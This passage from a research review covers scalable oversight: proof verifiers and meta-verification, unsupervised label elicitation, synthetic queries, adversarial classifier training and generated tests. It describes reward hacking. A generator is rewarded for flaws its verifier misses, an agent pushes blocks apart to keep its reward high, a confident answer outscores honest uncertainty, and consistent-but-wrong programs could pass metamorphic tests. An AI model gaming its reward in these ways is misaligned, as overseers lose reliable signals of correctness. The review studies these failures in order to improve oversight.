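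On held-out proofs, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores remained equally accurate. However, the same meta-verifier supplied both the quality scores and the reward, so some of the increase could reflect analyses that scored higher without being better. New scores from experts would have been stronger evidence.

There is good evidence that model verifiers sometimes reject invalid proofs for wrong or incomplete reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged 888 university-level proofs that experts had annotated. GPT-5.5 at one setting rejected 73.8% of the invalid proofs, the highest share of any model, but it rejected only 53.6% for reasons that matched the experts'. More than a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had wrong or incomplete reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest share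 of invalid proofs rejected for matching reasons, at 55.8%. The test was unusually hard because Kong and colleagues had selected proofs on which a verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed.

A meta-verifier can reduce invented faults, but it does little about missed ones. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how Nvidia's Nemotron models were trained for olympiad problems, used a similar check to produce training examples. Its instructions tell the meta-verifier to ignore anything the verifier considered correct. If the verifier overlooks the division by zero and reports no faults, the meta-verifier has nothing to check.

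### Training a model to assess its own proofs

DeepSeek next used the verifier to train a generator, a model that writes proofs. Before this training, the generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them. The researchers therefore had it write an assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

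The assessment scores well if its verdict matches the verifier's and its reasons pass the meta-verification check. The table shows the reward in four cases, assuming the reasons pass the check whenever the two verdicts match.

| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatal error | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
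| Fatal error that the verifier misses | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The second and third rows give the generator an incentive to report errors it can't fix. The last row is a problem because a proof with an error the verifier misses gets the same reward as a correct one. As the generator improves, the verifier will probably miss a larger share of its remaining errors, so the verifier has to improve too, which requires labels on new and harder proofs.

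### Labelling new proofs automatically

At first, people labelled the new proofs with help from the verifier, which wrote several analyses of each proof for them to review. The researchers noticed that this review was the same task as meta-verification, so they automated it:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verification step checks each analysis that reports a fault m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
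3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. Otherwise, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

The paper gives no values for n, m and k, so suppose they are 8, 5 and 2. Suppose also that five analyses find no fault, one gives 0.5 and two give 0. If both analyses that gave 0 have the support of at least three of their five checks, the system labels the proof 0, even though most analyses found no fault. If only one of those two has that support, the system discards the proof or asks an expert. If none of the three analyses that found a fault has it, the label is 1.

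This rule is better suited to finding faults than a majority vote, which would have passed the proof in the first case. A few analyses that find an error can outweigh many that miss it, and the checks prevent a single invented fault from outweighing the other analyses.

The automatic process replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figures. A figure for how often experts found an error in a proof labelled 1 would be especially useful, since a proof can receive that label without any positive evidence that it is right.

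### Which results experts judged

DeepSeek's results also depend on who did the marking. Its own verifier marked some of the tests, and human experts marked others.

| Test | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house contest problems | DeepSeek's verifier, 8 analyses per proof | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas |
| 31 shortlisted olympiad problems, 2024 | DeepSeek's verifier, 32 analyses per proof | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs |
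| International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam competition, 2024 | Experts | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | DeepSeek's experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's olympiad model on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |

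The first two results are weak evidence. The generator had trained to satisfy an earlier version of the same verifier, while GPT-5 and Gemini had not, so any errors that both versions missed would have favoured DeepSeek's model. The competition results are much stronger evidence, because experts read the proofs and the system had not trained on their verdicts. They show that a model can learn to write very good proofs largely from another model's scores, though not that every score was right.

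The competition results provide a small test of the verifier. The system completely solved 20 problems in the three contests, and each proof had passed 64 separate analyses. Even if experts had found no errors in any proof that passed all 64, a sample of 20 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. The rate could be higher for research problems, which differ from contest problems in length and style.

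### From "no fault found" to "correct"

DeepSeek's method assumes that a proof is more likely to be valid if many attempts to find faults in it have failed. This is reasonable, but the failed attempts are weaker evidence of validity when faults are harder to see.

If a single analysis catches a certain flaw with probability q, at least one of 64 independent analyses catches it with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁶⁴. For q = 5%, that is about 96%, so repetition turns a rather poor verifier into a good one. For q = 1%, it is only about 47%. If the verifier can't detect the flaw at all, q is 0 and repetition doesn't help.

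Suppose a generator writes 1,000 proofs for hard problems, and 100 are correct. Most of the incorrect proofs contain a flaw that each analysis catches 5% of the time, but some flaws are harder to see. For simplicity, assume that checks remove all invented faults, so every correct proof passes.

| Proofs | Number | Pass 64 analyses | Pass 640 analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 100 | 100 |
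| Flaw caught 5% of the time | 800 | 30 | 0 |
| Flaw caught 1% of the time | 80 | 42 | 0 |
| Flaw never caught | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of passing proofs that are correct | | 52% | 83% |

After 64 analyses, the process has eliminated about 90% of the flawed proofs, but almost half of the proofs labelled "correct" are still wrong. With 640 analyses, it eliminates nearly all the remaining flawed proofs, except for the 20 whose flaws the analyses cannot detect.

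A verifier's average catch rate doesn't show whether running it repeatedly would catch more flaws. A verifier that catches half of all flaws might have a 50% chance of catching each one on each run, in which case a few repetitions would find nearly everything. Or it might always catch the same half, in which case repetition would be useless. Real verifiers probably fall in between. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of invalid proofs that repeated votes could reject rose at first and then levelled off.

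The more candidate proofs a system tries, the weaker the evidence that a passing proof is correct. On the hardest problems, DeepSeek's system started with 64 proofs and had the model revise the best ones using the faults found, stopping when one proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. If each analysis has a 5% chance of catching a proof's flaw, the proof has only a 3.8% chance of passing all 64. But if the system tries 100 such proofs with independent results, there is a 98% chance that at least one passes.

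Each extra analysis, like each repeated check by a person, is another chance to reject a correct proof. Rejecting every proof that draws a complaint could therefore discard many correct ones, which is why DeepSeek's meta-verification is important.

Without special training, many models make the opposite mistake and accept too many invalid proofs. In tests by Kong et al., Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and 62.1% of the invalid ones. If half the proofs in a batch were valid, a proof it accepted would have only a 61% chance of being valid. Kong et al. trained a stricter verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and required eight separate passes to accept a proof. They also added about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples, after strong models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had approved them. The repairs followed experts' suggestions, but those two models failed to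 reject more than a quarter of the invalid proofs in the paper's test, so some of the repaired proofs may still have been wrong.

### Looking for specific faults

A model can catch more flaws in a proof by focusing on one part at a time. Nie and colleagues built OSVerify, which repeatedly splits a solution into two parts and asks a model to look for errors in the whole solution and in every part. A second step classifies each alleged error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. As with critics that help people, confirming a named fault should be easier than finding it.

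Nie and colleagues set a limit on how many valid proofs a system may reject, then measured how many invalid ones it could remove. If p is the share of valid proofs, F the share of valid proofs the system rejects and R the share of invalid ones it rejects, then an expert has to read an average of

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / [p(1 − F)]

proofs for each valid one found. The next table applies this formula to their results for one fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, assuming that 5% of proofs are valid and the system rejects 5% of those.

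| Method | Invalid rejected, Putnam problems | Proofs read per valid one | Invalid rejected, research problems | Proofs read per valid one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 13.3 | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with a trained error checker | 89.6% | 3.1 | 62.3% | 8.5 |

The experts would save a lot of time, but they would still have to read every proof that passed. On the research problems, more than a third of the invalid proofs got through even the best version. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold using proofs whose correct labels they knew. For a new kind of problem, a developer would need a trusted sample to set it, or would have to hope that a threshold from similar problems still worked.

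OSVerify also flagged mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the team examined. Nie and colleagues state that OpenAI's internal models had missed them. A mistake in a paper doesn't necessarily undermine its main result, but this is further evidence that a paper can contain errors even when one system finds none.

### Labels that fit together

DeepSeek's verifier learned its standard from experts' scores. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to do without external labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained further as an assistant. ICM searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that don't contradict each other.

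For a set of labelled examples D, the score is

U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(labelᵢ | exampleᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures mutual predictability. To calculate each term, the system hides one label, shows the model all the others and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labelled true. The constant α, initially 50, sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

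Suppose the model gives the probabilities below for four claims: 7 × 8 = 56, 7 × 8 = 54, 9 × 6 = 54 and 9 × 6 = 56. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels | Probability of each hidden label | Contradictions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.9 for all four | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, true, true, false | 0.2 for the wrong label, 0.7 for the others | 2 | −136.0 |
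| All true | 0.95 for all four | 4 | −14.3 |

The correct labels score much better than a set with one mistake, because "correct arithmetic" is a pattern the model has learned. But labelling everything true scores better still, since "always true" is also easy to predict. The penalty for contradictions is too small to prevent this, so ICM also removes contradictions directly whenever it adds a label.

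The search works roughly as follows:

1. The system gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score improves. If the score gets worse, it may still accept the change, but this becomes less likely as the search continues.

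The last rule helps the search escape a poor set of early labels. On one task, starting with eight wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

Wen et al. then trained Llama models on the labels and compared these models with ones trained on reference labels or crowd workers' labels.

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on crowd workers' labels | Trained on ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
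| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% | | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a question about a common misconception true? | 92.0% | | 90.9% |
| Which chatbot answer is more helpful and harmless? | | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | | 79.7% |

Five people who tried the last task were right only 60% of the time, so the model had an ability that human labels could not have taught it. On the third task, an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority verdict of four people, while each training label came from one person. ICM may have done better there because it was better than one person at predicting what several people would prefer.

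The researchers also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels and the other using a reward model trained on Anthropic's high-quality human labels. They scored about the same on average, but the ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model gave these scores, so this comparison also used a model as the judge.

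ICM's mistakes did less harm than random ones. Its labels produced better results than a set of correct labels with enough flipped at random to match ICM's accuracy. This seems to contradict the usual rule that random errors are safer than systematic ones. One plausible explanation is that ICM's errors tend to match mistakes the pretrained model would make anyway. Training on them would leave those mistakes uncorrected but wouldn't disrupt what the model has already learned.

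### Where the information comes from

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can produce accurate labels even though nobody supplies any, because the information comes from pretraining. A model trained on enough mathematics already has some ability to recognize a correct solution, and the search for coherent labels uses that ability. Their theory predicts that such methods work when the pretrained model's predictions closely match the process that generates the true answers.

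For the same reason, ICM can't find a standard that the model has no basis for predicting. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. A check would easily reveal that failure. It would be more dangerous if the labels followed a different but equally coherent standard, such as common misconceptions, because they would look just as consistent as correct labels.

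### Simpler methods and harder tests

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which components of ICM mattered. Even examples with random labels helped a lot, probably because they showed the model what kind of task it was. The researchers also tried bootstrapping, a simple method that uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next. Combined with the removal of contradictions, it achieved 83–100% of the improvement from putting correctly labeled examples in the prompt. ICM's elaborate search may therefore contribute little on these tasks.

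They also found reasons for caution about the original results. On the misconceptions task, ICM's consistency rule used the answer key to group answers. For a question about the largest European city that isn't a seat of national government, the rule forced London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg to share a label. A model that knew London was wrong would then also label the other three correctly, so the result relied partly on outside information. When the researchers ran the published code on the chatbot task, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%. Wen and colleagues had reported that a member of their own team independently replicated the findings with different code and another model.

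The good results also depended on small training sets. With about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000, models trained on correct labels gained around 10 points, while those trained on their own labels gained much less, didn't improve or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that a model can learn something new from a large set of correct labels, while its own labels can only bring out what it already knows. They did not test ICM at this size.

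*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, used less convenient data to test bootstrapping and several methods that read a model's internal activity. It didn't test ICM, so the results suggest weaknesses ICM may share but don't establish them.

Their first test added a feature that might be more salient to the model than the truth. When the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers also asked for political statements to be labelled for factual accuracy, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely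 than the statement's accuracy.

The second test used unbalanced data, which is common when people want to detect something rare. The methods had to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, given training data that was 99% or 100% safe. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one 0.5. Only one method exceeded 0.75, and it had learned from easy labelled examples of a different task, so the imbalance didn't affect it. On maths problems, however, some methods did as well when the training data contained only wrong solutions as when it was balanced.

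In the third test, the researchers mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, which have no agreed true or false answer, so the methods should have been uncertain about them. All the methods were about as confident about the political statements as about the maths, or more so. Canavan and colleagues add that bootstrapping labelled every politically liberal answer as correct. A check for contradictions would not catch this, because the labels are consistent with each other.

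Combining several predictors or adding easy labelled examples helped in some cases, but not reliably. These experiments used small or medium-sized Llama models that answered without writing out any reasoning. Newer models may do better, but this would be hard to check for a developer who uses these methods because nobody can supply the correct labels.

### Whether frontier laboratories use these methods

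*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising models when human effort is limited or the models are more capable than their supervisors. The paper is about a different kind of audit and makes this claim in passing. Whether the claim is true depends on how broadly one reads it.

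If "protocols" means structured procedures such as debate or full iterated amplification, none of the cases here contradicts the claim. If the word is used more broadly, DeepSeekMath-V2 is at least a partial counterexample. DeepSeek released the model and documented how models replaced human annotators in the last rounds of its training. But it was a specialised mathematics model, not the company's main product, and its verifier originally learned from scores that experts provided.

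The Claude 4 Sonnet experiment is weaker evidence. It used a frontier model and data from Anthropic's ordinary training, but the researchers built the assistant to compare two sources of labels, and nothing in their paper indicates that Anthropic released it.

Constitutional AI is the clearest case of model-produced labels being used in production, since Anthropic has said it trained its Claude models this way. However, people can often judge whether an answer is harmful, so this case mostly shows that model labels can save labour. It provides little evidence that a laboratory can reliably supervise work its staff can't assess.

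OpenAI has said that it hides chains of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. This also implies that it uses such graders, but it doesn't show how accurate they are on tasks without an answer key. Laboratories publish little about how they train their main models, so the lack of documentation of more elaborate protocols is only weak evidence that they don't use them.

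## Synthetic inputs as cases to label

The methods described so far label existing cases, such as patches, proofs or videos. Developers can also create synthetic inputs, which are cases that a person or program generates for labelling and that did not occur in the collected data.

Invented cases can be more useful than collected ones. A random sample may contain only a few patches that crash on empty input, but a programmer could write 30 more in a day. A model also already handles most collected cases well, so labeling them improves it little. And some cases that a model should learn to call unsafe, such as driving a car off a cliff, are too dangerous to collect.

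Creating an input is separate from deciding its label. Suppose a developer asks a language model to add a bug to a working patch and labels the result "faulty". If the change is harmless, the label is wrong. Having a person or a test judge the new patch avoids this mistake but adds a step.

### Questions that people couldn't answer

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, analysed learners that choose their own questions. In a membership query, the learner picks any item and asks whether that item belongs to the concept being learned. One of her examples is the concept of one poker hand beating another. The learner can make up two hands and find out that a pair of twos does not beat a pair of jacks, even if those hands were never dealt.

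Well-chosen questions can save many labels. Suppose a type of shelf holds any load up to some limit between 0 and 1,000 kg. An engineer who always tests the load halfway between the heaviest that held and the lightest that failed will know the limit to within 1 kg after ten tests. Testing ten loads picked at random would typically narrow the limit to a range of about 180 kg.

But being able to invent inputs doesn't help a learner that has no information about which ones to try. Angluin shows that if the concept contains only one string of n binary digits, a learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 membership queries to find it. For 20 digits, that is over a million. A bug that only one input triggers is equally hard to find this way.

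Synthetic inputs also give no information about which inputs are common. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that synthetic inputs can't reduce the number of examples needed to guarantee good predictions regardless of which inputs are common. If nearly all real loads fell within the one-kilogram range still uncertain after the engineer's ten tests, those tests would be of little use.

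Baum and Lang applied queries to neural networks. In their early experiments, the function to learn was another network with random weights, so a program could answer every query. Ordinary training got stuck on the larger networks and still fit only 90% of the training data after 150 hours of computing. Learning by queries avoided this problem.

In 1992, they tried the same approach on handwritten characters, with people answering the questions. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that many of the generated images were unrecognisable hybrids of several symbols. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People labelled such images very inconsistently, and the attempt failed.

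The method caused the blurs. To find the boundary between 5s and 7s, the algorithm has people label images close to it, which are the ones people find hardest to classify. An image that is informative in theory can therefore be nearly worthless because people can't label it reliably.

As a rough calculation, suppose a model considers two labels equally likely for a blurred image. A reliable answer would provide one bit of information, but if people answer wrongly 40% of the time, their answer provides only 0.03 bits. A clear image that the model already classifies with 90% confidence, and that people always label correctly, provides 0.47 bits, about 16 times as much.

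One response is to let people answer "I don't know". Angluin and colleagues analyse learners that receive such answers, and in one version it doesn't matter how the learner finally classifies those items. That makes sense for a synthetic blur that nobody would write, but not for an ambiguous medical scan.

Another way to get cases to label is to choose the most informative ones from a collection of real cases. In an example from Settles, a model learned to separate messages about baseball from messages about hockey. With 30 labels on the messages it was least sure about, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 73% when the 30 labeled messages were random. Real messages are always readable, but this approach can't supply a case that never occurred.

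The difficulty disappears if the label doesn't come from a person. Settles describes a robot that designed experiments on yeast, each combining a mutant with a mixture of nutrients. The label was whether the yeast grew, so no combination was too strange to label. Choosing experiments this way cost a third as much in materials as always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random.

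### ReQueST: inventing behaviour for a person to judge

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) tried to generate cases that are both informative and recognisable. Their method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), creates short pieces of behaviour, such as a car leaving the road, for a person to label. The labels are used to train a reward model before the agent uses it in the real environment.

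A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. ReQueST first trains a generative model on recordings of earlier behaviour. This model estimates how plausible a trajectory is:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and each other factor is the probability of the next state given the previous state and action. When the states are images, the system compresses each one into a short list of numbers and works with those.

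It then searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is an acquisition function, which estimates how useful a label would be. The second term penalises implausible behaviour, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one trajectory has J = 5 and log p = −20, and another has J = 3 and log p = −5. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 3 and 2.5, so the system selects the first for labelling. With λ = 0.2, they are 1 and 2, so it selects the second, which is more realistic.

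ReQueST uses four acquisition functions:

| Function | What the system searches for | What a label can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, Jᵤ | Behaviour on which several reward models disagree | Doubt about which model is right |
| High reward, J₊ | Behaviour with the highest predicted reward | Bad behaviour that scores well |
| Low reward, J₋ | Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward | A shortage of unsafe examples |
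| Novelty, Jₙ | Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | Gaps in the data |

J₊ is the sum of the predicted rewards along the trajectory, and J₋ is the negative of that sum. Jₙ averages −exp(−distance) over pairs of new and labelled states, so a trajectory scores lower when its states are close to labelled ones.

Jᵤ uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each reward model's prediction is from the average prediction. If one of two models gives a state a 90% chance of being safe and the other gives it 10%, Jᵤ is 0.37. If both give it 50%, Jᵤ is 0, because the predictions match even though both are uncertain. Jᵤ is also 0 if both models make the same confident mistake. J₊ can expose some of those shared mistakes, because it looks for behaviour with high predicted reward, whether or not the models' predictions differ.

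The main loop works as follows:

1. The system generates one trajectory for each acquisition function.
2. The person labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. The system retrains its reward models, four neural networks in these experiments, on all the labels collected so far.
4. The process repeats until the person is satisfied with what the reward models treat as good and bad.

The agent then plans its actions using the average prediction of the four networks. The reward for a step is the sum of each label's probability multiplied by its fixed value. In one task, the values were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe, so a step with a 70% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe had a reward of 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3.

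### What the ReQueST experiments found

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, a navigation task and a car-racing game. Its final performance was at least twice as good as that of learners that received labels only for cases from the training environment.

The navigation task shows why. The agent trained from the lower left corner of a square but was tested from the upper right, where it had to get around a trap to reach its goal. The comparison learners almost never came near the trap during training, so they had no labels for it, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST could get labels for any point in the square. Its reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

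ReQueST also revealed a mistake in the reward model before the agent could act on it. The first examples showed neutral states in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, so the model predicted even higher rewards in the far corner. The search for high predicted reward produced examples from that corner, and their labels corrected the mistake.

The best value of λ depended on the task. When λ is 0, the system can choose every state freely, even if no action leads from one to the next. A very large λ, taken literally, would limit its queries to the most probable behaviour, however uninformative. Reddy and colleagues instead use "λ = ∞" to mean that the search chooses actions to maximise J and the generative model determines what happens next.

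For the digits, an intermediate λ worked best. Navigation needed λ = 0, as the researchers intended, because this let the system place the agent directly in the trap. In the racing game, λ = ∞ worked best. Freely chosen states produced incomprehensible images, so the researchers also started each imagined drive from a real recorded state.

The acquisition functions also varied in usefulness. Removing Jᵤ hurt performance on digits and navigation, while removing J₋ hurt most in the racing game, where unsafe states were otherwise rare. Novelty helped with digits at first, but later produced many images of the same few digits, which wasted labels.

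When the digit and navigation tests used the same kinds of starting state as training, ReQueST did no better than learners that used real cases, and sometimes worse. Invented cases were useful because the collected ones were incomplete.

A program gave all the labels in these experiments. For digits, it compared each image with known examples and always returned an answer, even when the image was strange. The results therefore show which questions would be useful to ask a labeller who never gets confused, but not that ReQueST solved the problem Baum and Lang ran into.

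### People judging imagined scenes

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the program with people. Their agent had a first-person view of a simulated arena, where it had to eat three apples without falling off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, which provided the data for a model that predicts future video frames. One contractor then spent 10 hours labelling clips generated by the model, drawing a curve for each clip to show how good each moment was, from −1 to 1. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and another 200 came from searches for the highest and lowest predicted rewards. Labelling took 6% of the human time, and the rest went into making the generated scenes realistic enough to judge.

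The agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement-learning agent ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all by contractors who were exploring. Leaving those falls out of the data made no significant difference to the agent's safety.

The agent barely managed to eat one apple when the only labels were "good", "neutral" and "unsafe". About 10 of the first 500 clips showed it eating one, so the reward model had almost no good examples to learn from. The curves provided information even in clips where the agent only moved towards an apple. However, the optimal behaviour under the curves was to stand next to an apple forever, so the researchers added a programmed bonus for eating it.

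In a second arena, the distance between two blocks determined the reward. The standard agent hardly attempted the task. Instead, it pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high. Only ReQueST's agent did the task, although it often touched the blocks in the smaller arenas.

### Adversarial examples written by people

People can also invent cases to make a model fail. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this with a classifier that reads three sentences of a story and decides whether a proposed next sentence introduces an injury. A false negative, meaning a missed injury, stood in for a catastrophic failure.

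The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story fragments. Contractors then tried to write passages that contained an injury but that the classifier gave less than a 5% chance of containing one. Later, they had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers trained the classifier on the new examples and had contractors attack it again.

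In one example that fooled the classifier before this extra training, the narrator claims to be fine, someone points to the narrator's hand, and the example ends with the statement that it is the only one. The most serious of ten sampled examples that fooled the fully trained classifier only implied that a character's father had died.

Before training, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to fool the classifier without the tool and 13 minutes with it. After training, they took 44 and 26 minutes. Because the classifier was harder to fool, each new example took about twice as long to find.

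Synthetic inputs need to be labelled separately, because they often don't contain what they were meant to contain. Contractors were supposed to submit only fragments that they believed contained an injury, yet labellers found one in only 46% of the handwritten examples and 62% of those written with the tool for training. Many of these examples were probably borderline. Labellers found an injury in just 21% of the 12,514 paraphrases produced by GPT-3, but the researchers had kept only paraphrases that the classifier considered safe, which favoured harmless ones.

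On ordinary stories, the extra training made no measurable difference. The classifiers missed two or three of 2,447 injuries both before and after it. They missed so few because they were extremely cautious, and they also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That was acceptable because the system could generate another sentence, but few tasks have such an easy alternative.

### Judging an answer after seeing its consequences

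A synthetic input can also be a simulated outcome. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate an answer right after reading it, so their rating depends on what they expect to happen next, and a persuasive answer can raise those expectations. *RLHS* (2025) instead shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the answer, an approach called hindsight simulation.

Suppose a shopper asks whether a laptop can run a program, and the assistant doesn't know. An honest "I'm not sure" gets 3 points out of 5, while a confident "yes" gets 5. If the evaluator instead sees what happens after the purchase before scoring, the "yes" gets 5 points if the program runs and 1 if it doesn't. If the program runs 40% of the time, the "yes" averages 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 points, so the honest answer scores higher with 3.

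*RLHS* reports that training on hindsight feedback made the advice significantly more useful than training on immediate feedback did. Users remained highly satisfied. The evidence comes from three simulated consultancy tasks and experiments with people.

The method uses a prediction instead of waiting for the real outcome, so the prediction has to be accurate enough. If the simulator shows the program running 80% of the time, the confident answer averages 4.2 points and again scores highest, as it does at any simulated success rate above 50%. A simulator with access to the specifications may easily predict whether a laptop meets a shopper's needs, but predicting how a transit system will fare in ten years is the same problem that made the label hard to get in the first place. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple query to the simulator may be inadequate for long processes with many stages.

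### Generated tests for programs

Synthetic inputs work well for software because a program can run on thousands of them. Some failures can be labeled without knowing the correct output, such as a patch crashing on an empty list. A generator that picks list lengths from 0 to 100 at random has a 99% chance of trying an empty list at least once in 500 tests, but one that picks lengths from 1 to 100 will never find the bug.

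Other faults produce a wrong answer instead of a crash. If a trusted solution exists, the tester can run it on the same inputs and compare the results. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) did this for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. A language model proposed test inputs, and a program altered them to make many more. With about 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%, because the original tests had labelled many faulty programs as correct.

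Metamorphic testing works without a trusted solution by checking whether two outputs satisfy a known relation. Suppose a program finds the shortest route on a map where every road is two-way. If it returns 12 km from A to B and 15 km from B to A, at least one answer is wrong. Doubling the length of every road should also double the answer, and closing a road should never make the shortest route shorter.

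In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, Le, Afshari and Su (2014) used a relation of this kind to test compilers, which translate source code into programs a computer can run. They recorded which parts of a program ran on a particular input, deleted some of the parts that didn't, and compiled both versions. The two versions should give the same output on that input, so a difference indicates a bug even if the correct output is unknown. In eleven months, they found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers.

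A broken relation proves that something is wrong, provided the relation is valid, but an intact one is much weaker evidence that the program is correct. For example, a route program that always returns 0 passes all three tests above. This makes metamorphic tests a risky reward for training, because a model could learn to write programs that are consistent but not correct. Adding even a few routes with known lengths would rule out the simplest of these programs.

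### Cases the generator leaves out

Labels on synthetic inputs can correct only the mistakes that those inputs expose. In ReQueST's digit experiment, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. But the generative model had trained on all ten digits, so it could produce the missing ones. A developer who doesn't know which inputs are missing can't make sure that the generative model has trained on them.

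Sometimes it is enough to label cases close to the danger. In the 3D arena, people could explore near the edge without falling off and label those positions as bad. Rahtz and colleagues point out that this won't always work, because a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest collecting data with plastic cups and hoping the model generalizes to porcelain.

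People also think of only some of the possible cases. The contractors who attacked the injury classifier tended to write borderline cases, especially once it became more robust. When Ziegler and colleagues used the same tool themselves, they found more serious and direct injuries that the classifier still missed, partly because they tried different strategies. If one group takes longer to find a classifier's mistakes, that is therefore weak evidence that another group would fail to find them.

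Even a generator that covers every kind of case can produce them in the wrong proportions, which skews the probabilities a model learns. Suppose half the synthetic cases are dangerous, compared with 5% of real ones, and a model trained on the synthetic cases gives a particular case a 90% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 9 to 1. If dangerous cases look the same in both sets, and safe ones do too, the correct odds for a real case are 9 × 5/95, or about 0.47 to 1, which is a 32% chance. To make this correction, a developer has to estimate the real rate, which takes a trusted sample of real cases.

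### Whether people judge imagined cases the same way

Reddy and colleagues illustrate their method with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a train from a track with several people on it to a track with one. They note that such a question can reveal values that everyday situations never test. But people may not do what they say they would.

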